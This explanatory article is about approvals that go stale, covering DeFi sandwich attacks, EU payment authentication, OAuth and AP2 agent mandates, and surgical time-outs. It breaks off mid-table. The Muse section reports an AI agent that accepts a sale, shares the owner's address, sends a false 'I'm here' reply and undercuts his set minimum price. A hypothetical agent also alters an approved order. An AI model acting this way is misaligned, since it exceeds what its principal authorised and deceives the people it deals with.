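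A tighter limit has the same drawback to a lesser degree. If Elena had allowed only 0.1%, someone else's purchase of about 1,510 USDC would have been enough to cancel her trade. Such failures are normal in trading. Tenderly's *Investigating a Failed Transaction*, a guide for programmers, traces a real Uniswap trade that reverted because its output was below the signed minimum.

### The deadline

The transaction also has a deadline, after which the contract reverts it whatever the price. Without one, a trade submitted with too low a fee could wait for days and then go through.

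Suppose Elena's trade waits while the price of ETH falls from 3,000 to 2,700 USDC. Her 30,000 USDC would now buy about 11 ETH, but the minimum in her transaction is still 9.851 ETH. The limit protects her against prices worse than the one in the preview, but it doesn't stop somebody else from taking the difference when the market moves in her favour. She may also have changed her mind about buying.

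The wallet has to fix the deadline when Elena signs. If a contract computes it as twenty minutes after the time the trade runs, the deadline check will always pass.

### How a sandwich works

Anyone who reads Elena's pending transaction can see the size of her purchase and the lowest amount she will accept. An automated trading program, or bot, can use this information to "sandwich" her purchase by placing one trade just before it and another just after.

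1. The bot spends about 7,565 USDC in the pool and receives about 2.515 ETH, which raises the price.
2. Elena's trade runs and delivers almost exactly her minimum of 9.851 ETH.
3. The bot sells its 2.515 ETH at the higher price for about 7,716 USDC.

The bot gains about 151 USDC. Elena receives 0.0495 ETH less than the preview showed, which is worth about the same at the pool's new price. The bot can't gain more by spending more in the first step, because Elena's trade would then revert, leaving the bot with ETH and no buyer to push the price up.

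The limit therefore caps her loss, but a bot can also use it to work out how much it can take. With a limit of 5%, the bot could spend about 78,000 USDC before her trade and gain about 1,500. In practice, it would keep less, because real pools charge a fee on each trade and bots pay builders for their place in the block.

The ceiling is relative to the preview, so it can be higher than 0.5% of what Elena would otherwise have received. If someone sells 5 ETH to the pool before her trade, her 30,000 USDC would buy 10 ETH. A bot can still reduce that to 9.851 ETH and take about 0.149 ETH, three times as much as it could have taken without that sale.

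*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a real sandwich attack from 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ETH on a little-known token, RATO, and received about 157 million units. If a bot had not bought RATO just before, the trader would have received about 167 million, or 6% more. The bot made about $128. If the trader's wallet had previewed the higher figure, the slippage limit must have allowed a shortfall of nearly 6%.

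### How common are sandwiches?

*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), an early study of this kind of trading, modelled the auctions in which bots offer higher fees to have their transactions placed earlier. Sandwich attacks became especially prominent on Ethereum around 2020.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent count of sandwiches, covering trades on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. On Ethereum, it found 1,786,785 sandwiches of publicly visible trades. That averages about 1,600 a day, though the daily number fell sharply over the period. One bot made more than half of these sandwiches.

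The total depends heavily on what counts as a sandwich bot. The researchers included a bot if at least 25% of its trades were sandwiches. The total would be about 760,000 with a 33% threshold and 2.74 million with a 10% threshold.

Estimates of the money lost are even less certain. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a company that offers protection against sandwiches, examined a public dashboard in March 2026 that showed bots making $4.7 million in profit over 30 days. Three trades in almost worthless tokens accounted for 99% of that total. In one of them, a person had spent $1.44 and the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. After correcting those three trades, the post estimated that bots made an average of less than a dollar per sandwich and that traders lost about 37 cents for every $10,000 traded on Ethereum's exchanges.

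Flashbots has an interest in showing that trading has become safer, but the post describes each of the three trades in enough detail for others to check. By early 2026, sandwiches on Ethereum appear to have cost traders little on average. Solana, another large blockchain, had far more of them: Heimbach and colleagues found 28 million, which earned the bots a net 345 million dollars. The daily number had roughly halved by the end of the study, to about 20,700.

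### Trades without a useful limit

On 12 March 2025, someone swapped 732,583 USDC for 18,636 USDT, another token worth about a dollar, in six trades on Uniswap. According to ForkLog's *Sandwich-attack victim swapped $732,583 for $18,636*, the trades reportedly allowed slippage of 100%, so the minimum output was zero. A bot had a block builder process its transaction before the trader's, which moved the price. With an accurate preview and a slippage limit of 0.5%, the trader could have lost at most about $3,700 this way.

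The trader may not have been a victim. A developer at DeFi Llama, a data service, suggested that some very bad trades may be money laundering, in which someone holding stolen funds deliberately loses them to a bot run by that person or an accomplice. If this trade was one of them, the trader left out the slippage limit on purpose.

An earlier, smaller case looks more like a mistake. The Block's *Trader makes error in XMON unlock strategy* (2023) describes a trader who wrote a custom contract and forgot to include a slippage limit. A sandwich attack left the trader with less than $4 from a $10,000 trade. Exchange websites usually fill in a limit by default, but a person who calls the contract directly has to set one.

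### A contract that changed after the preview

In early 2025, Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reported a theft that exploited the wallet's preview. A fraudulent website offered the victim a small payment of ETH. The wallet simulated the transaction and correctly showed a tiny amount coming in. The thieves then changed the state of their contract so that the same transaction would empty the wallet. The victim signed about 30 seconds later and lost 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000.

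The theft was large, but the method was still rare. Scam Sniffer attributed $471,000 of January 2025's phishing losses to simulation spoofing, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January*. This one theft probably accounts for nearly all of that amount.

Scam Sniffer, a company that sells protection against such frauds, recommends that wallets refresh the simulation before important steps, show its age, and warn people when it's old. A new simulation just before signing would have exposed this theft, because the contract had already changed. It wouldn't help if the contract changed after the user signed but before the transaction was included in a block.

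A condition on the result, such as "my balance must not fall", would stop both versions, because the blockchain would undo the theft when the condition failed. Uniswap's minimum works because Uniswap's contract enforces it, but a thief's contract won't enforce a condition that protects the victim, so the check has to be in code that the signer trusts. For example, a wallet whose account is itself a smart contract could call the other contract, compare the resulting balances with the approved ones, and revert everything if they don't match.

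*TxT* sets out the conditions under which a transaction will produce the same result as in its test, and presents a tool that uses them to let people preview and confirm a transaction. The paper reports that the tool prevented the exploitation of more than twice as many vulnerabilities as existing defence tools combined.

Even an enforced rule such as "my ETH balance must not fall" wouldn't protect Elena's other tokens or stop a contract from gaining permission to take her ETH next week.

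### Hiding the trade until it runs

Elena can also send her transaction through a private service directly to the builders. This keeps it out of the public mempool, where bots could see it and more easily trade ahead of it. This is now the normal method on Ethereum. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public share of trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026, and *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* puts the private share at 85%.

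Bots carried out 30,607 sandwiches of private trades over the three years, against almost 1.8 million of public ones, even though most trades were private by the end. About 92% of the sandwiches of private trades made a profit before fees, compared with 99% for public trades, because the bots often had to guess where in a block the victim's trade would land. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that private mempools made sandwiches rare and mostly unprofitable on rollups, which are cheaper networks that settle their accounts on Ethereum. Most of the patterns that simple detection methods flagged on rollups were false alarms.

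The protection depends on everyone who handles the trade. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024, which cost the victims $409,237.

Order-flow auctions are one likely source of exposure. They show pending trades to selected bots, which bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards, and return part of the proceeds to the user. The auctions reject bids that would harm the user, but a bot can use what it learns there to trade through another channel. Heimbach and colleagues found two thirds of the victims of profitable private sandwiches in the records of at least one auction. This doesn't prove that the auctions were the source, since the same trades may have passed through other services. Some auctions hide part of each trade, but a bot that watches two of them may be able to combine what each reveals.

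Private trades can also become public by accident. Occasionally, a block reaches Ethereum's computers too late to join the chain. Its trades go back to waiting, but they are now public. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 such trades that bots then sandwiched.

Elena would need the minimum even if nobody could see her trade in advance, because other people's purchases from the same pool would still make her preview inaccurate. A 30,000 USDC purchase would leave her with 9.707 ETH whether or not the buyer had seen her trade.

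### Orders that state an outcome

Elena's transaction names a particular pool. She could instead sign an order such as "sell 30,000 USDC for at least 9.851 ETH before three o'clock" and let others decide how to fill it. On CoW Swap, an exchange that works this way, companies or individuals known as solvers compete to offer the best result. A solver can choose the route just before execution, using current prices, so the trade doesn't depend on which route looked best when Elena signed, and the contract still enforces her minimum.

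Elena depends on competition and the exchange's rules to get a better price than her minimum. CoW Swap requires solvers to meet another minimum price that isn't part of the signed order. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, a post on CoW's forum, acknowledges that the team didn't promptly investigate some alerts about solvers' trades because it was busy with other work.

A signed minimum gives little protection if it is set too low, as a trade in March 2026 showed. A user of Aave, a lending service, tried to convert $50.4 million worth of one token into AAVE, Aave's own token, through CoW Swap, and received only about $36,000 worth. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) sets out both companies' accounts.

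The available routes had far too little AAVE for sale for such a large order. The best quotes would have returned 5 to 6 million dollars' worth, already a loss of about 90%, but an outdated technical limit in CoW Swap's software rejected them. The one quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, and the software used it to set the minimum. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* cites an Aave engineer who put the slippage allowance at only 1.21%. Taking 1.21% off 329 gives about 325, which matches the signed minimum of 324.94 AAVE that Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* reports. The order delivered 327.24 AAVE, so it correctly passed the contract's test.

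During execution, a solver with a better route also won two auctions but never submitted the trade. There were signs that the transaction had leaked from a private channel. According to data The Block cites, a block builder extracted about $34 million from the trade and a bot made about $9.9 million. None of this violated the signed condition, which required only more than 324.94 AAVE.

The user had seen a warning of a 99.9% price impact and ticked a box accepting a possible total loss. A tight slippage limit couldn't prevent the loss, because it compared the result with the quote, which already included the loss. Comparing the quote with the market price would have revealed it. At about 110 dollars per AAVE, 50.4 million dollars was worth roughly 458,000 AAVE, about 1,400 times the minimum the user had signed for.

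Aave has since announced a block on trades with a price impact above 25%, which users can turn off in the settings. Unlike the slippage limit, the block checks whether the previewed outcome is reasonable before the user signs the trade.

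## Payment approvals limited by payee, amount, uses and time

In the European Union, a customer's approval of an online payment is normally valid for one amount and one payee. Suppose Farah, a bakery's bookkeeper, pays a flour supplier 8,400 euros through her bank's website. The bank shows her the amount and the supplier's name, and she confirms with two kinds of proof, such as a password and her phone. This produces an authentication code, which the bank checks before it sends the money. Under Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code is specific to that amount and payee, and a change to either invalidates it. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

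If malicious software replaces the supplier's account number after Farah confirms, the code no longer matches the payment, so the bank has to refuse it. The bank must also protect the information on her screen, because otherwise the software could display the supplier's name while she approved a payment to a thief. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method, and according to the European Banking Authority, the customer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

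For a batch of payments, the code covers only the total amount and the list of payees. If Farah approves 6,000 euros for the miller and 4,000 for the dairy, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list, so the code would still be valid under a literal reading of Article 5. A bank could prevent the swap by tying the code to a fingerprint of the whole file, like the one Classmethod's engineers shared for their Terraform plan. This would also work for batches with thousands of account numbers, which worried one questioner at the European Banking Authority.

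The dynamic linking rule still applies, but a new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive will replace the current directive, on which it rests. The Council of the EU adopted its positions on both texts on 29 October 2026, and Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that they were still waiting for the European Parliament in mid-November. They will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to PwC Legal. Banks will therefore have to follow the existing rule until at least the autumn of 2028.

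### Four limits on one supplier payment

Dynamic linking limits what an approval covers. An approval can also have a limit on the number of uses, an expiry time, and a way to revoke it. Suppose Farah approves the flour payment at 10 a.m. and the bakery's payment program sends it at 4 p.m.

| Limit | Farah's approval | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 8,400 euros to the supplier's account | a larger payment or a different payee | the same payment going out twice |
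| Number of uses | one | a second payment on the same approval | a payment made weeks late |
| Expiry | five o'clock the same day | a payment after five | any change before five |
| Revocation | Farah or her manager can withdraw it | a payment after the program receives the withdrawal | a change that nobody notices |

The regulation also allows each authentication code to be used only once. This stops a thief or a faulty program from reusing Farah's code, but a colleague could still approve a second copy of the same invoice. That approval would have its own code, so the payment program has to compare invoice numbers to detect the duplicate.

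Single use also creates a problem with retries. If the connection fails just after the program sends the payment, the program can't determine whether the bank received it, and requesting a new approval could lead to a second payment. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a remedy for requests from AI agents. The receiving system saves a tracking number with each accepted request. If the same caller repeats an identical request, the system returns the original number and does nothing else.

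Expiry reduces the risk by limiting the time between approval and payment, but the supplier could still recall the flour one second after Farah approves the payment. The amount and payee would still match, and the approval would be unused, unexpired and not yet revoked. To catch the recall, the program has to check the state of the order again just before paying.

### OAuth requests for one payment

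OAuth is a common standard that lets a program use a person's account at another company without her password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with each request. Traditionally, the token carries a broad permission such as "make payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a way to request a much narrower permission.

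1. Farah's accounting program sends the bank a structured request that names the action, the amount, the currency and the payee's account.
2. The bank's authorization server shows her these details and asks for her consent.
3. If she agrees, the server issues a token with the details attached.
4. The bank's payment service allows only what the details permit.

The authorization server must reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. If it ignored unknown fields, a misspelled limit could disappear without anyone noticing.

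A structured request can still cover more than its author intended. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program lists two actions, "read" and "write", and two kinds of data, "contacts" and "photos". The server treats this as a request for all four combinations. A program that only needs to read the contacts and write the photos has to send two separate objects.

The standard provides common fields for the location, action, type of data, particular resource and level of privilege, but none for the number of uses. Its sample token allows a program to start a payment and lasts 3,600 seconds. A bank that wants the token to work only once must add that rule itself. There is also no standard way to test whether a new request falls within an earlier approval. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another.

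### Signed mandates for AI shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sets rules for purchases made by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that today's payment systems are designed for a person to be present at checkout and offer little support for delegating authority to software.

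Version 0.2, which PPC Land dates to 28 April 2026, uses two signed records. A Checkout Mandate states what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment for it. FARIGATE, which makes software for checking these records, warns that they differ from the Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates described for version 0.1. According to the blog No Hacks, each mandate can be open, containing the buyer's conditions, or closed, tied to one final transaction.

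When the buyer is present, she approves a finished checkout. Eco, a payments company, describes what happens next. The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details, which verifies it and returns a payment credential. The agent then passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the checkout matches the one it created and starts the payment. Both sides keep receipts that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

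When the buyer will be absent, she signs open mandates in advance, with conditions such as which merchants and items are acceptable. Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. An open mandate is a standing approval whose conditions work much like the minimum in Elena's blockchain order. The agent can use current prices and availability while the buyer is away.

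A buyer's conditions protect her only against changes she thought to rule out. If she allows two tickets for Saturday's concert at up to 80 euros each, and the organiser replaces the main act before the sale opens, the purchase still meets her conditions. A limit on the total also requires someone to track purchases. Two ticket shops could each receive the same mandate, find two tickets that meet her conditions, and accept the order. Neither shop can see the other's sale, so the company that releases the payment credentials is better placed to keep count.

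### Revoked tokens that still work

A service can check an access token by verifying the issuer's signature and the expiry time inside the token. This is fast because the service doesn't have to contact the issuer, but it doesn't detect revocation. If Farah revokes a 60-minute token after 5 minutes, the service will keep accepting it for another 55 minutes.

The alternative is to contact the issuer, either every time or at intervals. Suppose an agent makes 600 small payments an hour under a standing approval:

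| How the payment service checks | Longest time a revoked token can work | Contacts with the issuer in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry, 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Signature and expiry, 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 12 |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for 1 minute | 1 minute | 60 |
| Asks the issuer before every payment | the time between the answer and the payment | 600 |

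Shorter-lived tokens and more frequent checks reduce the exposure, but they make payments depend more on the issuer. If the issuer goes offline, the service in the last row has to stop paying or start accepting tokens it can't check. Even when the issuer is online, that service has a small gap, because Farah can revoke the token after the issuer replies but before the payment is released. A program whose lease runs out just after it checks the time has the same problem. The bank can close the revocation gap by keeping revocations and payments in the same database and using a single transaction to check for a revocation and release the payment.

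Large systems face a further problem because they keep copies of their permissions in many places, and the copies don't all update at once. Google's 2019 paper on Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube, describes this as the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add text to it. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the text Charlie added after Bob was removed.

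Requiring the latest permissions for every check would prevent this but slow the system down, because servers around the world would often have to wait for distant data. Zanzibar instead records the order of events. When Charlie saves the text, Zanzibar checks that he may edit the document and issues a small token called a zookie. The zookie contains a timestamp later than every permission change already made, including Bob's removal, and the document service stores it with the new text. When somebody tries to read that text, the service sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar uses permissions at least as recent as the zookie's timestamp. Bob's request therefore fails, even though Zanzibar may use slightly old data.

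The same method could protect a payment system. If the bakery removes a clerk's right to release payments and then loads a new batch, the batch can carry a timestamp later than the removal. A server with older permissions would have to update them before letting anyone release that batch. But the clerk might still be able to release an earlier batch for a short time, because its timestamp allows the server to use permissions from before the removal. Zanzibar's method guarantees that a revocation applies to later content, but not that every revocation takes effect immediately.

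### An "always allow" permission on Facebook Marketplace

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than an ordinary chatbot. Robb gave Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so it could reply to buyers without his approval each time.

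Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer the address and arranged a pickup for that evening. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the visit from his screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" At 9:38, the buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb had expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. After going through the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing his address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Meta executive David Singleton said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

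Meta's reply is compatible with Robb's complaint. Muse had permission to send messages, but Robb thought he was approving only answers to questions such as what colour the keyboard was. The same permission also let Muse accept a price or tell a stranger where someone lives. A shorter expiry would have helped little, since the buyer turned up within a day. Robb needed a narrower scope, with a separate approval for agreeing to a sale or a visit. Meta already has separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases.

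The false "I'm here" was a different fault. Whether the message was true depended on where Robb was that evening, and no permission he gave weeks or minutes earlier could establish that. The system should have confirmed he was at home before sending the reply.

For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept 100 dollars less than the minimum he had set. Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged this error. Unlike the keyboard sale, the suggestion went against an explicit limit. A limit given only as an instruction to a language model works only if the model follows it, whereas a bank's software checks the amount against the code and refuses a payment that doesn't match.

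### Approvals by face scan

In late 2026, two opinion articles on Biometric Update, a trade news site, proposed tighter limits on approvals for AI agents. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who confirms an order for machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address. The scan proves who gave the approval, but she gave it for the original order. He recommends tying the approval to the transaction on her screen and giving it an explicit time limit, such as five minutes.

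In his example, the order changes after two minutes, so a five-minute limit wouldn't prevent the fault, but tying the approval to the displayed transaction would. The time limit helps with a different problem he raises, in which the agent uses an approval for one payment to make another later in the same login session.

Tsipursky says that Oracle, a software company, announced plans on 28 October to let businesses require a biometric check by an authorized employee before an agent carries out sensitive operations. He also says that an emerging Human Approval and Presence Specification is meant to connect proof of a live person to the approval of a particular action. He does not say that either includes a time limit, so the expiry appears to be his own proposal, and he gives no results from testing it.

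In the article on retries, an imaginary employee, Emily, asks an agent for access to a customer's data. Her confirmation covers one request, works once and expires if unused. Just before granting access, the system checks that she still works on that customer's account and that the approver still has authority over the data. If Emily has changed teams while waiting, the request goes back for review. This check catches changes in authority that a face scan or a five-minute limit would miss.

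### How many prompts can a person read?

Narrow, short-lived approvals require more prompts, which people may stop reading. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic links this rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate is by itself weak evidence of inattention, because a careful reader would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. A better test would insert known bad requests among the ordinary ones and measure how many of them people reject, both early in the day and after a hundred prompts. Tsipursky suggests a similar test of whether employees notice when the agent in a simulation quietly changes a term of a purchase.

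Sending fewer requests to a person is worthwhile only if the rules that select them work well. Let c be the share of bad requests she catches when she sees every request. Let s be the share of bad requests that the rules send to her, and d the share of those that she catches when she has fewer to read. The shorter list is better if

s × d > c.

Suppose an approver catches 25% of bad requests when she clicks through 200 prompts a week. If the rules cut this to 20 prompts but still send her 75% of the bad requests, and she catches 80% of those, she stops 60% in total. If the rules send her only 25% of the bad requests, she stops 20%, slightly less than the 25% she caught with 200 prompts.

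European payment law makes this kind of selection. A bank may skip the authentication code for an online payment of up to 30 euros if such payments since the last full check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Under the five-payment limit, at most 150 euros could go out unconfirmed. After a customer confirms the first payment in a series, the bank may also skip the code for later payments with the same amount and payee. Both exemptions are standing approvals with limits that software can enforce.

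A third exemption is much broader. Once Farah confirms the flour supplier as a trusted payee, the bank may skip the code for any later payment to it. The exemption has no maximum amount or expiry date, although the bank must still monitor payments for fraud. It spares her a prompt for every delivery, but it also removes the check that would have shown her that an invoice was for 84,000 euros instead of 8,400. A bank could keep most of the convenience by asking for the code only when a payment is well above the supplier's usual amount.

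## Final checks before surgery and medication

Helen has a stone in her right ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. On 2 March she signs a consent form to have the stone removed, and the hospital schedules the operation for three weeks later. In the meantime, staff copy "right ureter" from the form onto a waiting list and then onto the operating schedule.

A clerk may type "left" while copying, or a porter may bring the wrong patient on the day. Paperwork that was correct when written can also go out of date. Small stones often pass without treatment, and Helen may have developed an allergy or changed her mind since 2 March.

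### From consent to incision

Many hospitals use two overlapping procedures to catch such problems. Under the Universal Protocol of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, staff verify the details beforehand, mark the site on the patient's skin, and hold a "time-out" immediately before the procedure. Relias Media's *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins* reproduces part of the protocol's wording. The Surgical Safety Checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) has 19 items in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room.

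At the first stage, called sign-in, Helen is still awake. She confirms her identity, the operation, which side it is on, and her consent. In the version used by Salisbury NHS, an English hospital trust (*WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, 2022), she gives her name and date of birth, and staff match her wristband with the consent form.

By the time-out, a patient under general anaesthesia can no longer answer questions. The mark on her skin records some of what she said earlier, and it must stay visible after staff have cleaned and covered the area. Guidelines from the Joint Commission (2003) allowed one exception to marking, for a surgeon who stayed with the patient continuously from the decision and consent until the procedure, presumably because a mix-up was unlikely. The time-out was still compulsory in these cases.

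During the time-out, the team stops other work as far as possible and agrees aloud on the patient, the site and the procedure. If anyone raises a question, the operation can't start until the team has resolved it. The WHO checklist adds several items, including whether the scans on display belong to the right patient and whether the patient has had any antibiotics she needs within the past 60 minutes.

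| What has happened since 2 March | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The porter has brought another patient | her own answer at sign-in, and her wristband |
| The schedule lists the left side | the consent form, the skin mark and the scan |
| Helen has changed her mind | her answer at sign-in |
| A nurse gave the antibiotic two hours ago | the 60-minute item at the time-out |
| The stone has passed | a new scan, or a question about her symptoms |

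The problem in the last row is the hardest for the checklist to catch. If the team displays the scan from February, it will agree with the consent form, the schedule and the mark, and everyone can do their checks correctly and still confirm an operation that Helen no longer needs. The team needs a new scan that morning, or at least someone to ask her whether she still has pain.

### Eight hospitals and Ontario

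In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for one group of patients, introduced the checklist, then recorded outcomes for a second group in the same operating rooms. The death rate fell by almost half.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals that adopted checklists around the time the province began requiring hospitals to report checklist use. It compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

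| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Day patients | about 10% | about 61% |
| Source of data on complications | trained data collectors | administrative records |

Neither study assigned the checklist at random, so other changes could have affected both results. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem. Their teams also knew they were taking part in a safety project, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching. The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the teams knew about the project either way, so this doesn't rule out the effect.

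The patients were different too. Ontario's figures include many minor procedures, with eye operations making up about a fifth of the total, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could be chance. Urbach and colleagues also acknowledge that administrative records are a worse source of data on complications than direct review, although this matters less for deaths.

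The two studies' results on deaths are closer than the headlines suggest. Ontario's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving. In the earlier study's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant either. The gap between the studies is harder to explain for complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals.

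One hospital, with about 9% of the patients, accounted for over a third of the overall fall in complications in the earlier study. Its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. This raised the average effect, but the combined result for deaths and complications remained significant when Haynes and colleagues removed any single hospital.

At the same hospital, the share of patients who received correctly timed antibiotics also rose, from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Across all eight hospitals, correct use rose from 56% to 83%. Three hospitals had to start giving the drug in the operating room instead of on the ward, where patients often faced delays before surgery. This shortened the gap between dose and incision, and may have helped patients more than reading the item aloud did, although the study can't separate the two effects.

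Neither study reports wrong-site operations separately. If one operation in 50,000 were at the wrong site, the study by Urbach and colleagues would include about two cases in each period, too few to show any effect. The studies therefore measure the effect of the checklist as a whole, including antibiotics and teamwork, and give almost no evidence of how often a time-out catches a wrong or outdated detail.

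### What teams do when they tick the boxes

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010, and in at least 98% after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial, published with the study, in which Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures. Most of the hospitals ran an educational programme when they introduced the checklist, but the province did not require formal team training.

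Surgical records can overstate how many safety checks staff completed. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. Staff completed 95% of the time-out items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The typical time-out lasted about 40 seconds.

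The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so the 47% excludes anything a nurse checked silently. Teams were also more consistent about the patient's identity and the procedure than about some other items. Even so, a hospital that relied on its records would think almost every time-out was complete. Staff also joined and left during operations, and nobody repeated any stage of the checklist for newcomers.

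Other studies have found a similar gap between reported and observed use of the checklist. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), based on 294 British operations, reports that compliance was high in hospital audits but performance was weaker under direct observation. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study of 212 blood-vessel procedures, in which Rennie and colleagues found that teams did less than they reported. More experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist.

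A Swiss hospital did much better. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports on 72 observed time-outs, in which teams completed almost every item 96 to 100% of the time. But the observers were in the room, and staff acknowledged them in about a fifth of all the situations they watched. The Danish and Belgian figures may be closer to ordinary practice, at least in those hospitals, because a camera that has been running for months is easier to forget.

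Better use of the checklist seems to go with better results, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell sharply only for patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist. Teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues think such differences explain much of the pattern.

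A quick time-out can still be useful. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, most time-outs took less than a minute, and at least one team member was distracted in about a tenth of them. Teams stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern. The hospital had no reported wrong-site or wrong-person operations during the study, but such operations are so rare that there would probably have been none without the time-outs.

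### What the reviews conclude

González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer complications and roughly a quarter fewer deaths. He rated confidence in them "critically low", partly because of flaws in how they combined results and checked for unpublished studies. Most of the underlying research was observational, so the results may reflect better hospitals using the checklist more often.

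*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies, of which only 38% described at all how teams completed the checklist. Among those, the benefits were clearer for communication, safety culture and the team's understanding of the case than for complications and deaths.

Careful use of the checklist probably has a modest benefit, but nobody has measured it well. Hospitals still have good reason to keep it, since a time-out takes about a minute and a wrong-site operation can remove a healthy organ. To get teams to carry it out properly, WHO (2009) recommends coaching, feedback and adaptation to local needs, which are harder to require by law than a completed form.

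### How often do surgeons operate on the wrong site?

In its annual review for 2024, the Joint Commission counted 1,575 reports of serious harmful events. About 8% of these, roughly 125, were operations involving the wrong patient, site, or procedure. Hospitals submit most of these reports voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that its figures cover only a small share of such events and can't establish rates or trends.

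For example, suppose American hospitals had 1,000 such operations in each of two years. If they reported 11% in the first year and 13% in the second, the count would rise from 110 to 130 even though surgery was no more dangerous. A hospital with a good safety culture may also report more cases than a careless one. The reports show that these mistakes still occur more than twenty years after the Universal Protocol. They also let investigators examine what went wrong in each case, but they can't show whether the protocol has made the mistakes less common.

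### One dose from prescription to bedside

After her operation, Helen stays in hospital. At eight in the morning her doctor orders a 10-milligram blood-pressure tablet for noon. A pharmacist approves the order, and the pharmacy sends the tablet to the ward. At eleven, Helen's blood pressure is low, so the doctor reduces the order to 5 milligrams. Her nurse, Daniel, still has the 10-milligram tablet and a list he printed at eight.

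If Daniel compares the tablet with his list, they match. With a barcode system, he scans Helen's wristband, and the software opens her current orders. He then scans the packet to identify the drug and its strength, and the software warns him if they differ from those orders.

| What has changed | Result of the scan |
|---|---|
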